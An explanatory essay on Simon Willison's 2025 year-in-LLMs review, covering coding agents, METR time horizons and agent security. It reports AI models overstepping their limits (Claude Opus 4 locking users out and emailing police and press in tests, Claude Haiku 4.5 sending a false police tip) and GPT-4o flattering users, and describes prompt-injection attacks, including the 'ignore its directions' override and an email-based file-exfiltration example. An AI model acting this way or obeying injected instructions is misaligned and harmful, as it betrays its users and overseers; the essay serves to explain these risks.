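# Simon Willison's "2025: The year in LLMs"

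## What is the review, and how did Willison write it?

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, published *2025: The year in LLMs* on his weblog on 31 December 2025. The post reviews the year's developments in large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has about 8,300 words in 26 short sections and is Willison's third year-end review of LLMs.

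A company makes an LLM by training a program on a very large amount of text until it can produce text, including computer code. To do anything else, an LLM needs tools, which are operations such as searching the web or running a command. The model writes a request, the software around it performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as an LLM that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent repairing a program might run the program's tests, read the failures, edit a file and run the tests again until they pass. The review also discusses open-weight models at length. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output) and run them on suitable hardware. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not release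 the parameters of their main models.

Willison writes as a software developer. His *About me* lists him as a co-creator of Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and as the maker of Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. He also wrote LLM, a command-line program that sends prompts to models from many companies. He has kept the blog since 2002.

He also named the security problem that comes up in all three reviews. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task when the passage to be translated told it to ignore its directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based the name on SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a careless program runs them.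 Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing LLMs.

### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

Willison's annual reviews have grown from 2,974 words for 2023 to 7,490 for 2024 and 8,273 for 2025, according to his series page, *LLMs annual review*. The series also includes two conference talks, from October 2023 and June 2025. He has continued to review the field since, in a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, and a September keynote, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*.

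In the first review, *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, Willison was most surprised that LLMs are fairly easy to build. A few hundred lines of Python can train a basic one, and its quality depends mostly on the training data. Training costs had dropped from millions of dollars to tens of thousands; he estimated about $35,000 for Microsoft's Phi-2. After Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, hobbyists got LLMs running on laptops, which he had expected to take years. But nobody had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4, and he thought nobody had a good way of measuring any of these systems. He needed weeks with a model to get a feel for it. He thought writing code might be the best use of LLMs. He also worried about companies training models on unlicensed work, and mentioned anecdotal reports of copywriters, artists and translators losing work.

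The same review contains the argument that shaped his view of agents for the next two years. He wrote that LLMs are gullible because they believe what is in their training data and then what is in the prompt. They have to, since a model that didn't accept its user's instructions would be useless. But an assistant that acts on someone's behalf has to read emails and web pages by strangers, and it can't safely make decisions if it believes what they say. Willison suspected that nobody would fully solve this without artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level abilities in every area, so he thought agents would have to wait.

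He later explained the mechanism more fully in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Instructions and content reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model cannot reliably distinguish what came from its user from what came from a stranger's web page.

The argument conflates two failures, believing something false and obeying the wrong person. An agent can sometimes catch a false belief by checking. In an example from the 2023 review, an LLM invents a programming function, the code fails, and the model reads the error message and tries again. Willison concluded that invented facts matter less in code than elsewhere. He did not ask whether agents might therefore work for code first, and he began 2025 by predicting that agents would fail again.

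By the time of Willison's second review, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, eighteen organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Some models of that class ran on his laptop. Prices had also fallen sharply. OpenAI had charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4; a year later its GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents. Willison calculated that Google's cheapest model could describe all 68,000 photos in his personal library for $1.68, a figure he checked three times because he did not believe it. He thought individual prompts now used far less energy, but that the rush to build data centres had made the overall environmental impact much worse. He picked out OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before answering, as the most interesting development of the final quarter.

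Willison had not changed his mind about agents. His new example was a Google search that had summarised a page of fan fiction and so described a film, "Encanto 2", that does not exist. He asked how good a digital travel agent could be if it cannot tell truth from fiction. The review ends by calling for better criticism of LLMs. Willison accepted most of the usual complaints, including those about jobs and training data, but thought it a disservice to tell people that the technology had no good uses.

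### What the 26 sections cover

The 2025 review has no chapters, and its sections follow one another rather loosely. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Sections | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities of models | 5 | Reasoning; tasks that take people hours; image editing by prompt; gold-medal results in mathematics and programming contests; drawings of pelicans on bicycles |
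| Agents and programming | 8 | Agents in general; coding agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Code; LLMs on the command line; "vibe coding"; the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting LLMs to tools; 110 small web tools that Willison built; programming by phone; ready-made test suites that agents can work against |
| Dangers of agents | 4 | Letting agents act without approval; models that report their users to the authorities; agents in web browsers; the "lethal trifecta" |
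| Companies, prices and hardware | 7 | $200-a-month subscriptions; Chinese open-weight models; Meta's Llama; OpenAI's lost lead; Google's Gemini; models that run on a laptop; public hostility to data centres |
| Language | 2 | "Slop"; Willison's favourite new words |

The review covers 2025 as a working programmer experienced it, which is narrower than its title suggests. Nearly half the sections are about agents or the programming people do with them. No section is about regulation, jobs, copyright or alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The closest to alignment is the section on models that inform on their users, which starts from a safety document that Anthropic published with Claude 4. The review doesn't mention sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. Some of these omissions are a change from earlier years, since the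 2023 review discussed lost work and unlicensed training data.

### Slop, and why definitions matter to Willison

Willison found the word "slop" in a post by a Twitter user, @deepfates, and wrote about it the next day in Willison (2024), *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. He used it for material that someone generates mindlessly with AI and pushes on people who never asked for it, such as the Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. He did not count all AI-generated content as slop. By the end of that year he had shortened his definition to AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed.

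The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, as Furman (2025) reported in *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'*. Its definition, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog the same day, is "digital content of low quality", usually made in quantity with AI. Willison's own test is slightly different because it concerns inconsiderate behavior rather than poor quality. A fluent, accurate report that nobody asked for or checked would count as slop under his test but probably not under the dictionary's.

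In the 2025 review, Willison hopes that slop will turn out less harmful than many people fear. He argues that the internet has always been full of junk, and that the job is still to find the good things and pass them on. This is one of the weaker passages, because he assumes that the people looking for good things can keep up with the volume. He concedes that he does not use Facebook, filters his other feeds carefully and might be missing "a growing tidal wave".

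Willison picks nine words of the year. The best known is "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming by prompt alone while forgetting that the code exists. "Context rot" is the decline in a model's output as a session gets longer, and "context engineering" is designing what the model gets to read. "Slopsquatting", a term from Seth Larson, is when an LLM recommends a software package that does not exist and a criminal publishes malware under that name. Nadia Eghbal's "extractive contributions" are offers of code that take an open-source project more effort to review than they are worth. An "asynchronous coding agent" works alone on a remote machine and returns the finished code. Willison coined the other three, which are "vibe engineering", which he was unsure about promoting, "vibe scraping", which he admits did not catch on, and "the lethal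 trifecta".

He collects such terms under a tag on his blog and insists on using them precisely. For years he avoided the word "agent". In August 2025, in one of the *54 posts tagged “definitions”*, he still accepted it only with a prefix that specified the kind of agent. He had once asked Twitter what the word meant and received 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini sorted into 13 groups. Willison argued that two people with different definitions in mind can debate passionately for some time about entirely different things.

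Part of this comes from his experience with "prompt injection". People began using the term for jailbreaking, which means talking a model into saying things its makers want it to refuse. They then wondered why anyone should care if a chatbot was rude, and missed the warning about stolen data. So in June 2025 Willison chose "the lethal trifecta", because nobody can guess what it means and anyone who wants to know has to look it up. He also thinks a good name can help people see that a practice is wrong. The word "spam" helped to establish that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and Willison (2024) told the *Guardian* that he hoped "slop" would do the same for unreviewed AI content.

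The review's conclusions also depend on how Willison defines his terms. He says that by "agent" he means an LLM running tools in a loop, and by that definition agents arrived in 2025. If "agent" meant a replacement for a human employee, that would be false, so a reader who skips his definition will think he claimed more than he did.

### Evidence and interests

Most of the evidence in the review comes from Willison's own use of LLMs. He used the web version of Claude Code almost every day after its October launch, and reports writing more code on his phone during the year than on his computer. He also draws on his blog, which he treats as a research archive. It has 67 posts from 2025 on Chinese AI, and 89 in all on his habit of asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He started the pelican test as a joke, then noticed that models that draw it well tend to be good at other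 things too, though he says he cannot really explain why.

Willison quotes people he trusts for explanations outside his own experience, such as Karpathy on how companies train reasoning models and the security researcher Johann Rehberger on why people grow careless with agents. He also reproduces a ranking of open-weight models by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and a chart from the evaluation group METR showing the length of tasks that models can complete. He doubts that METR's trend will continue but doesn't say why.

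This way of working is strong on programming tools, where he has a lot of experience and readers can often check his claims. Almost all of his 110 web tools come with a public history that links to the prompts he used. The approach is much less useful for judging whether other people got more done. The review has no controlled comparison of programmers with and without agents, and its only measure of Willison's own productivity is counts of what he made.

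In June 2025 Willison (2025) added a list of his financial interests to his site, calling his credibility one of his most valuable assets. He takes no money for writing about particular topics, but he gets early access to products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, often with free credits and often under a confidentiality agreement. Willison's *6 posts tagged “disclosures”* mentions a preview computer from NVIDIA, a flight and hotel from Microsoft, and a weekend with the web version of Claude Code before its launch. OpenAI also paid him and four other developers to try out GPT-5 in front of a film crew for a couple of hours.

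The review mentions some of this. Willison says that he was using a free allowance from Anthropic, given in return for previewing a model, and that he appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch video. His disclosures page, but not the review, says that OpenAI paid him for his time. The review ends with an advertisement for his monthly newsletter for readers who sponsor him for $10 or more a month. Weekly sponsorship of the blog began only in February 2026.

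Readers could reasonably discount Willison's enthusiasm for Claude Code a little on these grounds. But OpenAI is the only LLM vendor he says has ever paid him, and the review has a section on how OpenAI lost its lead.

Software developers received the review well. A blogger at werd.io, in a post that borrows its title, called it a must-read and agreed with Willison that the release of Claude Code was the most important event of the year. Programmers who argued about the review online were more divided. Some said that agents now made most of their routine changes, while others asked where all the extra software was.

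## Why did coding agents succeed after Willison predicted that agents would fail?

Willison had made an exception for coding agents. In January 2025 he was a guest on *Oxide and Friends*, a podcast that asks people to forecast the next one, three and six years. On his blog's *predictions* page, he lists his first one-year prediction as "Agents fail to happen, again" and the next as "... except for code and research assistants".

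To make the prediction testable, Willison defined an agent as an assistant that goes out into the world and acts semi-autonomously on someone's behalf. He called this the travel agent definition, because people who describe such an assistant always start with booking flights. He thought LLMs were too unreliable for the job and, above all, too gullible. An assistant with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains. He wrote that he would be very surprised if any model released in the next twelve months solved this problem.

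Willison believed in the two exceptions because he had already seen them work. Since early 2023, OpenAI's Code Interpreter had written Python, run it and used any errors to revise the code. Google's Deep Research could plan a series of searches and write up the results. He had used it to look for large pelican roosts.

In the review, Willison calls his prediction half right. The assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared, but agents that do useful work over many steps had, and the two breakout categories were coding and search. He had made exceptions for both in his prediction, though he doesn't mention this. Five days later, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, Willison (2026) judged himself more harshly: "With hindsight I did very badly". The remark covers all his forecasts, most of which were not due until 2028 or 2031. It is unfair to him as a verdict on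 agents, since he was right about which kinds would work. But he didn't foresee the scale of their success. He had listed coding agents as something that already worked, with no hint that they would change his own job within a year.

### From training to tools

Willison's explanation begins with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which a company gives a model problems that a program can check, such as a maths puzzle or a coding task with tests, and rewards the model when its answer passes. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, says that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back when something fails. He also says that RLVR added a lot of ability per dollar, and that companies ran it on computing power they had meant for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model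 learns from a mass of text. The models of 2025 were therefore about the same size as before but had much longer runs of reinforcement learning.

Willison did not see the use of reasoning at first. The early demonstrations solved logic puzzles and counted the Rs in "strawberry", which he never needed to do. He changed his mind when he saw that reasoning helped models use tools. A reasoning model can plan several steps, carry one out, look at the result and revise the plan. If a web search returns poor results, it can try a better query. A coding agent is a reasoning model with a programmer's tools, so it can start from an error message in a large program and trace the cause through several layers of code.

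In two 2025 competitions, models showed that they could reason both with and without tools. In July, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad without tools, on problems the organisers had written for the event. In September, their models did the same at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where they could run code.

Small gains in reliability matter a great deal to an agent, because it may call its tools hundreds of times in one job. If each call goes right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, a job of 100 calls succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each call goes right 99.9% of the time, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a modest improvement could make an unreliable agent dependable.

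Willison is inferring all this from outside the companies, and his account has changed. In the review, he describes reasoning as a general skill that turned out to suit tools. By May 2026, he was saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 using RLVR to improve their models' code, especially inside their own coding agents. The later account seems more likely to me than a lucky coincidence. It also suggests that gullibility isn't the only reason the travel agent didn't arrive, since a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether someone enjoyed their holiday.

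### Claude Code and the 110 tools

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, as the second item in its announcement of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison calls this quiet launch the most impactful event of the year. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Willison had spent much of 2024 on his own command-line program for LLMs and had begun to wonder whether the terminal was too niche. Claude Code's success showed that it wasn't. It helped that an LLM can supply the obscure syntax that puts people off. The other big labs released command-line agents too, and by 2 December Anthropic credited Claude Code with $1 billion in run-rate revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its current pace.

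Coding agents also moved off the programmer's computer. OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules came out in May, and Claude Code for web followed in October. All three run asynchronously and return their work as a pull request, a proposed change for the user to review. Willison enjoyed starting several agents at once, often from his phone.

Much of what Willison made this way was vibe coding in Karpathy's original sense. Karpathy accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back in without comment, and worked around bugs that would not go away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison dislikes the wider use of the term for any programming with AI, because that use leaves out the idea of forgetting that the code exists.

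The 110 small web tools he built in 2025 are mostly of this kind. They are often 100 or 200 lines long, with a lot of repeated boilerplate, so together they total perhaps 11,000 to 22,000 lines. He does use them, and by the end of December a counter he built had recorded 824 of his own visits across 97 pages. But until November, the code he considered significant was still on his laptop, where he reviewed it fully and tested it better.

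### Porting JustHTML

The HTML5 standard specifies how software should read a web page, even a badly broken one. The rules are complicated, so the html5lib project wrote thousands of tests that can check a parser (a program that reads HTML) written in any programming language. Willison calls such a collection a conformance suite. Emil Stenström spent a couple of months using coding agents to build JustHTML, a Python parser that passes the whole suite.

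Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, describes translating JustHTML with as little effort as possible. He gave Stenström's code and the tests to OpenAI's command-line agent and asked for a plan. He then had the agent build a version that could read one simple page, and told it to do the rest. He bought a Christmas tree and watched a film while it worked.

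| | The JustHTML port |
|---|---|
| Prompts from Willison | 8 |
| Time | About 4 hours in the text, 4.5 in the title |
| Result | About 9,000 lines of JavaScript in 43 commits (saved changes) |
| Tests | 9,200 passed, according to Willison; the agent's closing tally adds up to 8,892 passed and 13 skipped |
| Cost | $29.41 at the prices OpenAI charges developers; nothing extra on his $20-a-month plan |

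The two test counts differ, but the agent's tally contains no failures. Willison concluded that if you can reduce a problem to a robust test suite, a coding agent will very probably solve it. Like the automatic check in RLVR, the suite lets the agent find out whether each change helped, without anyone watching.

An example from 2026 supports him. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had an agent try about 120 experiments on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. Willison reports in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* that the software became 53% faster on its benchmarks, and he credits the 974 existing tests with making the effort possible.

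JustHTML was still a favourable case. The agent had a working parser to copy, and Stenström's agents had studied an earlier one written in Rust. Few problems come with thousands of tests, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Willison asked how much better the library would be if experts had spent several months on it. His next port went less well. Working entirely from his phone, he had Claude Code translate MicroQuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, into Python, and he reports in the review that it "mostly worked". By May 2026 he called the result buggy, slow and insecure, and admitted that nobody had needed it.

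Willison also hopes that conformance suites will help new technologies. Many people worry that LLMs will favour whatever is already in their training data and keep new programming languages from catching on. He advises anyone launching a language in 2026 to publish a suite with it, so that agents can learn by trying.

### Why he thought MCP might fade

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A company runs an MCP server for its product, and any compatible model can then use it. In May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral added support within eight days of each other. Willison attributes the rush to models having just become good at calling tools. He also suspects that companies under pressure to have "an AI strategy" saw an MCP server as an easy answer.

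Willison headed this part of the review "The (only?) year of MCP" because of Bash, the standard program for running commands in a terminal. An agent that can use Bash can do anything a person can do by typing commands, so it doesn't need a special connection to each product. Willison had hardly used MCP since he started using coding agents. To work with the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, he preferred its command-line program to its MCP server.

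Anthropic's Skills, introduced in October 2025, are simpler than MCP. A Skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, whereas MCP involves web servers and structured messages. In November, Anthropic also described a way for agents to write code that calls MCP servers, which avoids much of the text that MCP otherwise adds to the model's input.

This is a good argument about programmers, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Many chatbots and office products don't give the model a terminal, so a standard connection like MCP is still useful for them. Anthropic's November proposal kept MCP and changed how agents call it. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had also donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation. Willison does seem to have moved on from MCP, which he doesn't mention in his November 2026 account of the year's turning points.

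### How long a task can agents finish?

Willison cites METR's chart of task lengths as a measure of progress that doesn't depend on his own experience. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a five-hour horizon therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. This doesn't mean that it works alone for five hours, because it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

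Willison writes that the best models of 2024 managed tasks of less than 30 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly 5 hours in November 2025 (289 minutes, according to METR). That increase is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 112 days if it took a year. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the figure would have reached only about 100 minutes. So Willison was right to doubt that the trend would hold, although he didn't say whether he expected progress to be faster or slower.

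METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirms the faster pace. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 196 days on average. Since 2024, it has doubled every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on an enlarged set. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

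Measurement got harder as models improved. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought this guess was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

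In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Willison's account of RLVR would lead one to expect this.

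The horizon also tends to overstate how well agents would do in real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people METR times are new to the project, unlike most employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times what OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam criticizes the extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but gaps this large are a good reason not to equate a five-hour horizon with five hours of an employee's work.

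### The turning point moves to November

Willison began to revise his account of the year four days after publishing it. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point, where a slight improvement in the models opens up many harder coding problems. He later named GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5.2, which was released in December. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) says that before Opus 4.5 he did not rely on Claude Code day to day because he had to correct it too often. This seems to conflict with the review, where he reports using its web version almost daily from October. Perhaps he was using the web version for experiments and small tools. Either way, his "most impactful event" of 2025 was the launch of a product that he found dependable only nine months later.

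Other programmers noticed the same change. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The writer Paul Ford and the data scientist Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, also dated the change to those weeks. But Willison collected these posts under a tag named after the inflection point, so they are hardly a fair sample.

Coding agents probably improved steadily until fixing their mistakes took less time than doing the work by hand. Willison says something similar, and adds that the December holidays gave people time to try them. I doubt there was a sudden jump. Claude Code had reached its $1 billion run rate by 2 December, eight days after Opus 4.5 came out, so many customers must have found the earlier versions worth paying for. In METR's original figures, the time horizon rose from 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August to 289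 for Opus 4.5 in November, which is close to the usual pace since 2024.

His November 2026 post names three inflection points:

- **November 2025:** coding agents became reliable enough for daily work.
- **June and July 2026:** "Fable class" models arrived, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Given a goal and the right tools, they can solve a problem by brute force. Willison gave two of Anthropic's models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.
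- **September and October 2026:** models became good at 3D modelling and at making games. Willison told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a dull strategy game "a LOT more fun", and after 12 hours of playtesting by the model he found it deeply entertaining.

He has not decided whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth. The games are the most surprising item, because no automatic test can measure whether a game is fun. They seem at odds with METR's findings on judgement, though the evidence here is one man's opinion of his own games.

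### Do programmers produce more?

In January 2026, Willison predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026) that within a year it would become "undeniable that LLMs write good code". By then he was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand. In September he judged that "we're there now". This judgment covers the quality of the code but not how much more programmers get done.

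In the best-known experiment from 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 19%, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. METR randomly allowed or forbade the tools on real tasks in projects the developers knew well. The developers believed the tools had made them faster, which is a reason for caution about anyone's impression of their own productivity, including Willison's. But METR tested the tools of early 2025, well before the models that convinced Willison.

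Newer models seem to help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a training script using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with using no AI.

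Timing people on set tasks also misses software that would not otherwise exist. Chris Ashworth, who runs a theatre software company, used Claude Code to build a polished lighting-design program in a few days. Willison quotes him saying he could never have justified writing it before, because its audience is three people.

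## What does the review say about the dangers of agents?

A coding agent can use the same commands to repair a program, delete it or send it to a stranger. Willison worries most about outsiders taking control of an agent, though one section of the review is about models that act against their users.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection works because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. The attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the attacker.

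The two may have a common cause. In June 2026 Willison wrote about research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models recognise whose text they are reading. Hidden markers label each part of the text as the user's, the model's own and so on, but models seem to rely more on style. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning could make the model break its rules. When the researchers reworded this text without changing its meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

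Willison uses the term "the lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let prompt injection steal data. The agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. For example, an assistant might be able to read your email, open your files and send messages. A stranger emails you what looks like an ordinary enquiry, but it includes a line asking your assistant to forward a confidential file. When you ask for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads that line, treats it as part of the job and sends the file, using only the abilities you gave it.

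Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft, but each has a cost:

| What you remove | Why the theft fails | What you lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant has nothing worth stealing | Help with your own files and messages |
| Untrusted content | The stranger's instruction never reaches the model | Incoming email, web pages and shared documents |
| A way to send data out | The assistant may obey, but the file stays where it is | Replies, bookings and free use of the web |

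Willison thinks the third is by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. Blocking it completely is still hard, because a request for a web page or an image can carry stolen data in its address. Even a complete block would prevent only data theft, and an injected instruction could still make the assistant delete files or write a misleading summary.

Some companies sell "guardrails", filters that try to detect malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). In Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, from December 2025, the security researcher Sander Schulhoff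 said that guardrails don't work and that luck explained why there had been so little harm.

Willison chose the name so that people would have to look it up, and it has caught on. In the review, he says a healthy number of people are using it and, so far, nobody has misunderstood it. By August 2026 it was familiar enough for Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic to say that the company should have titled a post about Claude Code's defences "defeating the lethal trifecta". But Willison's advice has not spread as far as the name, since those defences check what the agent does and leave all three abilities in place.

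### YOLO mode and the Challenger disaster

Most coding agents ask for permission before almost every action. Users can switch this off, which programmers call YOLO mode. OpenAI's Codex accepts "--yolo" as shorthand for a much longer option that begins with "dangerously". Willison says an agent without these interruptions feels like a completely different product. He runs agents this way all the time despite knowing the risks, and says the problem is that it hasn't harmed him yet.

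He takes the argument from an essay by Johann Rehberger, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had known for years about a faulty seal called an O-ring, but launches kept succeeding and NASA stopped taking the danger seriously. Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same when they let a model's output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they drop human checks and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

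The argument explains how people come to underestimate a risk, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, because a safe practice also produces a long run of uneventful days. NASA had separate evidence that the seal was faulty. For agents, similar evidence comes from researchers who break into AI products to show that it can be done. In June 2025 Willison listed 17 such cases since April 2023, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left.

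Agents that ask for permission may not be much safer. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, a coding agent asked 1,053 paid developers to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through their work, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic had a reason to publish this result because it was promoting an automatic alternative, but Willison accepts that people stop reading the requests when they have to click "OK" every few steps.

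A better answer is a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can reach only what its owner allows. Claude Code for web and Codex cloud run on the companies' machines, so they can use YOLO mode by default without putting the user's computer at risk. The sandbox doesn't protect anything the user puts inside it, such as private code or passwords. If the agent can also read web pages and contact other sites, it has all three parts of the trifecta. The code it sends back can also do harm later if the user accepts it without a proper review.

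An agent can leak a user's files even when its network access is restricted. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a short list of sites by default. That list included Anthropic's own service, and in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's account there.

### AI in the browser

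A browser agent clicks, types and reads on the user's behalf, usually in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. It therefore starts with all three parts of the trifecta. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with such an agent, in October 2025, and Anthropic offered similar abilities in its Claude in Chrome extension. Google had put a Gemini button in Chrome, but Willison believed it only answered questions about pages.

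Willison calls an attack on a browser agent a "terrifying" prospect, because his browser has his most sensitive data and controls most of his digital life. The most detailed account of defences he had found came from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey described several layers of protection for the product OpenAI had just released, but also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

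Nine days before the review, Willison used Claude in Chrome to find an old setting in his account with Cloudflare, a web-hosting company, which took one minute and 45 seconds. He called it a very positive experience, but he watched the agent "like a hawk". Few people will watch an agent that closely for long, and it saves them little time if they have to.

### Models that report their users

The review's section on "snitching" draws on the Claude 4 system card, a safety document from May 2025. Anthropic's testers put Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it a command line and told it to take initiative. It frequently took "very bold action", such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Some people complained that Anthropic had made a model too ethical for its own good.

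The programmer Theo Browne turned the idea into a test called SnitchBench. He gave models the internal records of a fictional drug company that was hiding safety problems, along with simulated tools for sending messages, and counted how often they contacted the authorities or the press. He used two versions of the instructions, a mild one and one that told the model to act boldly. Willison, who recreated the test with his own software, reports that almost all the models do the same thing as Claude.

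The bold version of the prompt asks the model to serve values such as integrity and public welfare, and to "follow your conscience to make the right decision" even against normal procedure. Willison advises people not to put that in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and Anthropic had given similar advice. Because the bold prompt nearly asks the model to be a whistleblower, the results are weak evidence of what models do in ordinary work.

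SnitchBench tests whether a model will report wrongdoing that it has evidence of, and the messages in it reached no one. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a real Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) disclosed a series of such actions on real websites. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (*Fortune*, October 2026), the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Sending false information to the police is a worse failure than the behavior SnitchBench tests, and a warning about bold prompts doesn't address it.

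The review leaves out sycophancy, although Willison had written about it that spring. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Willison compared the system prompts before and after, and found that OpenAI had first tried to fix the problem by replacing an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery. In his June talk, *The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on bicycles*, he joked about the model praising a ridiculous business idea, but he saw a real problem in its encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The omission is odd because the flattering answers reached ordinary ChatGPT users, whereas the snitching happened in tests.

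### Did the predicted disaster happen?

In January 2026 Willison predicted "a Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm made of injected instructions that infect a programmer's computer, then add themselves to the software packages that person publishes. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that none had come.

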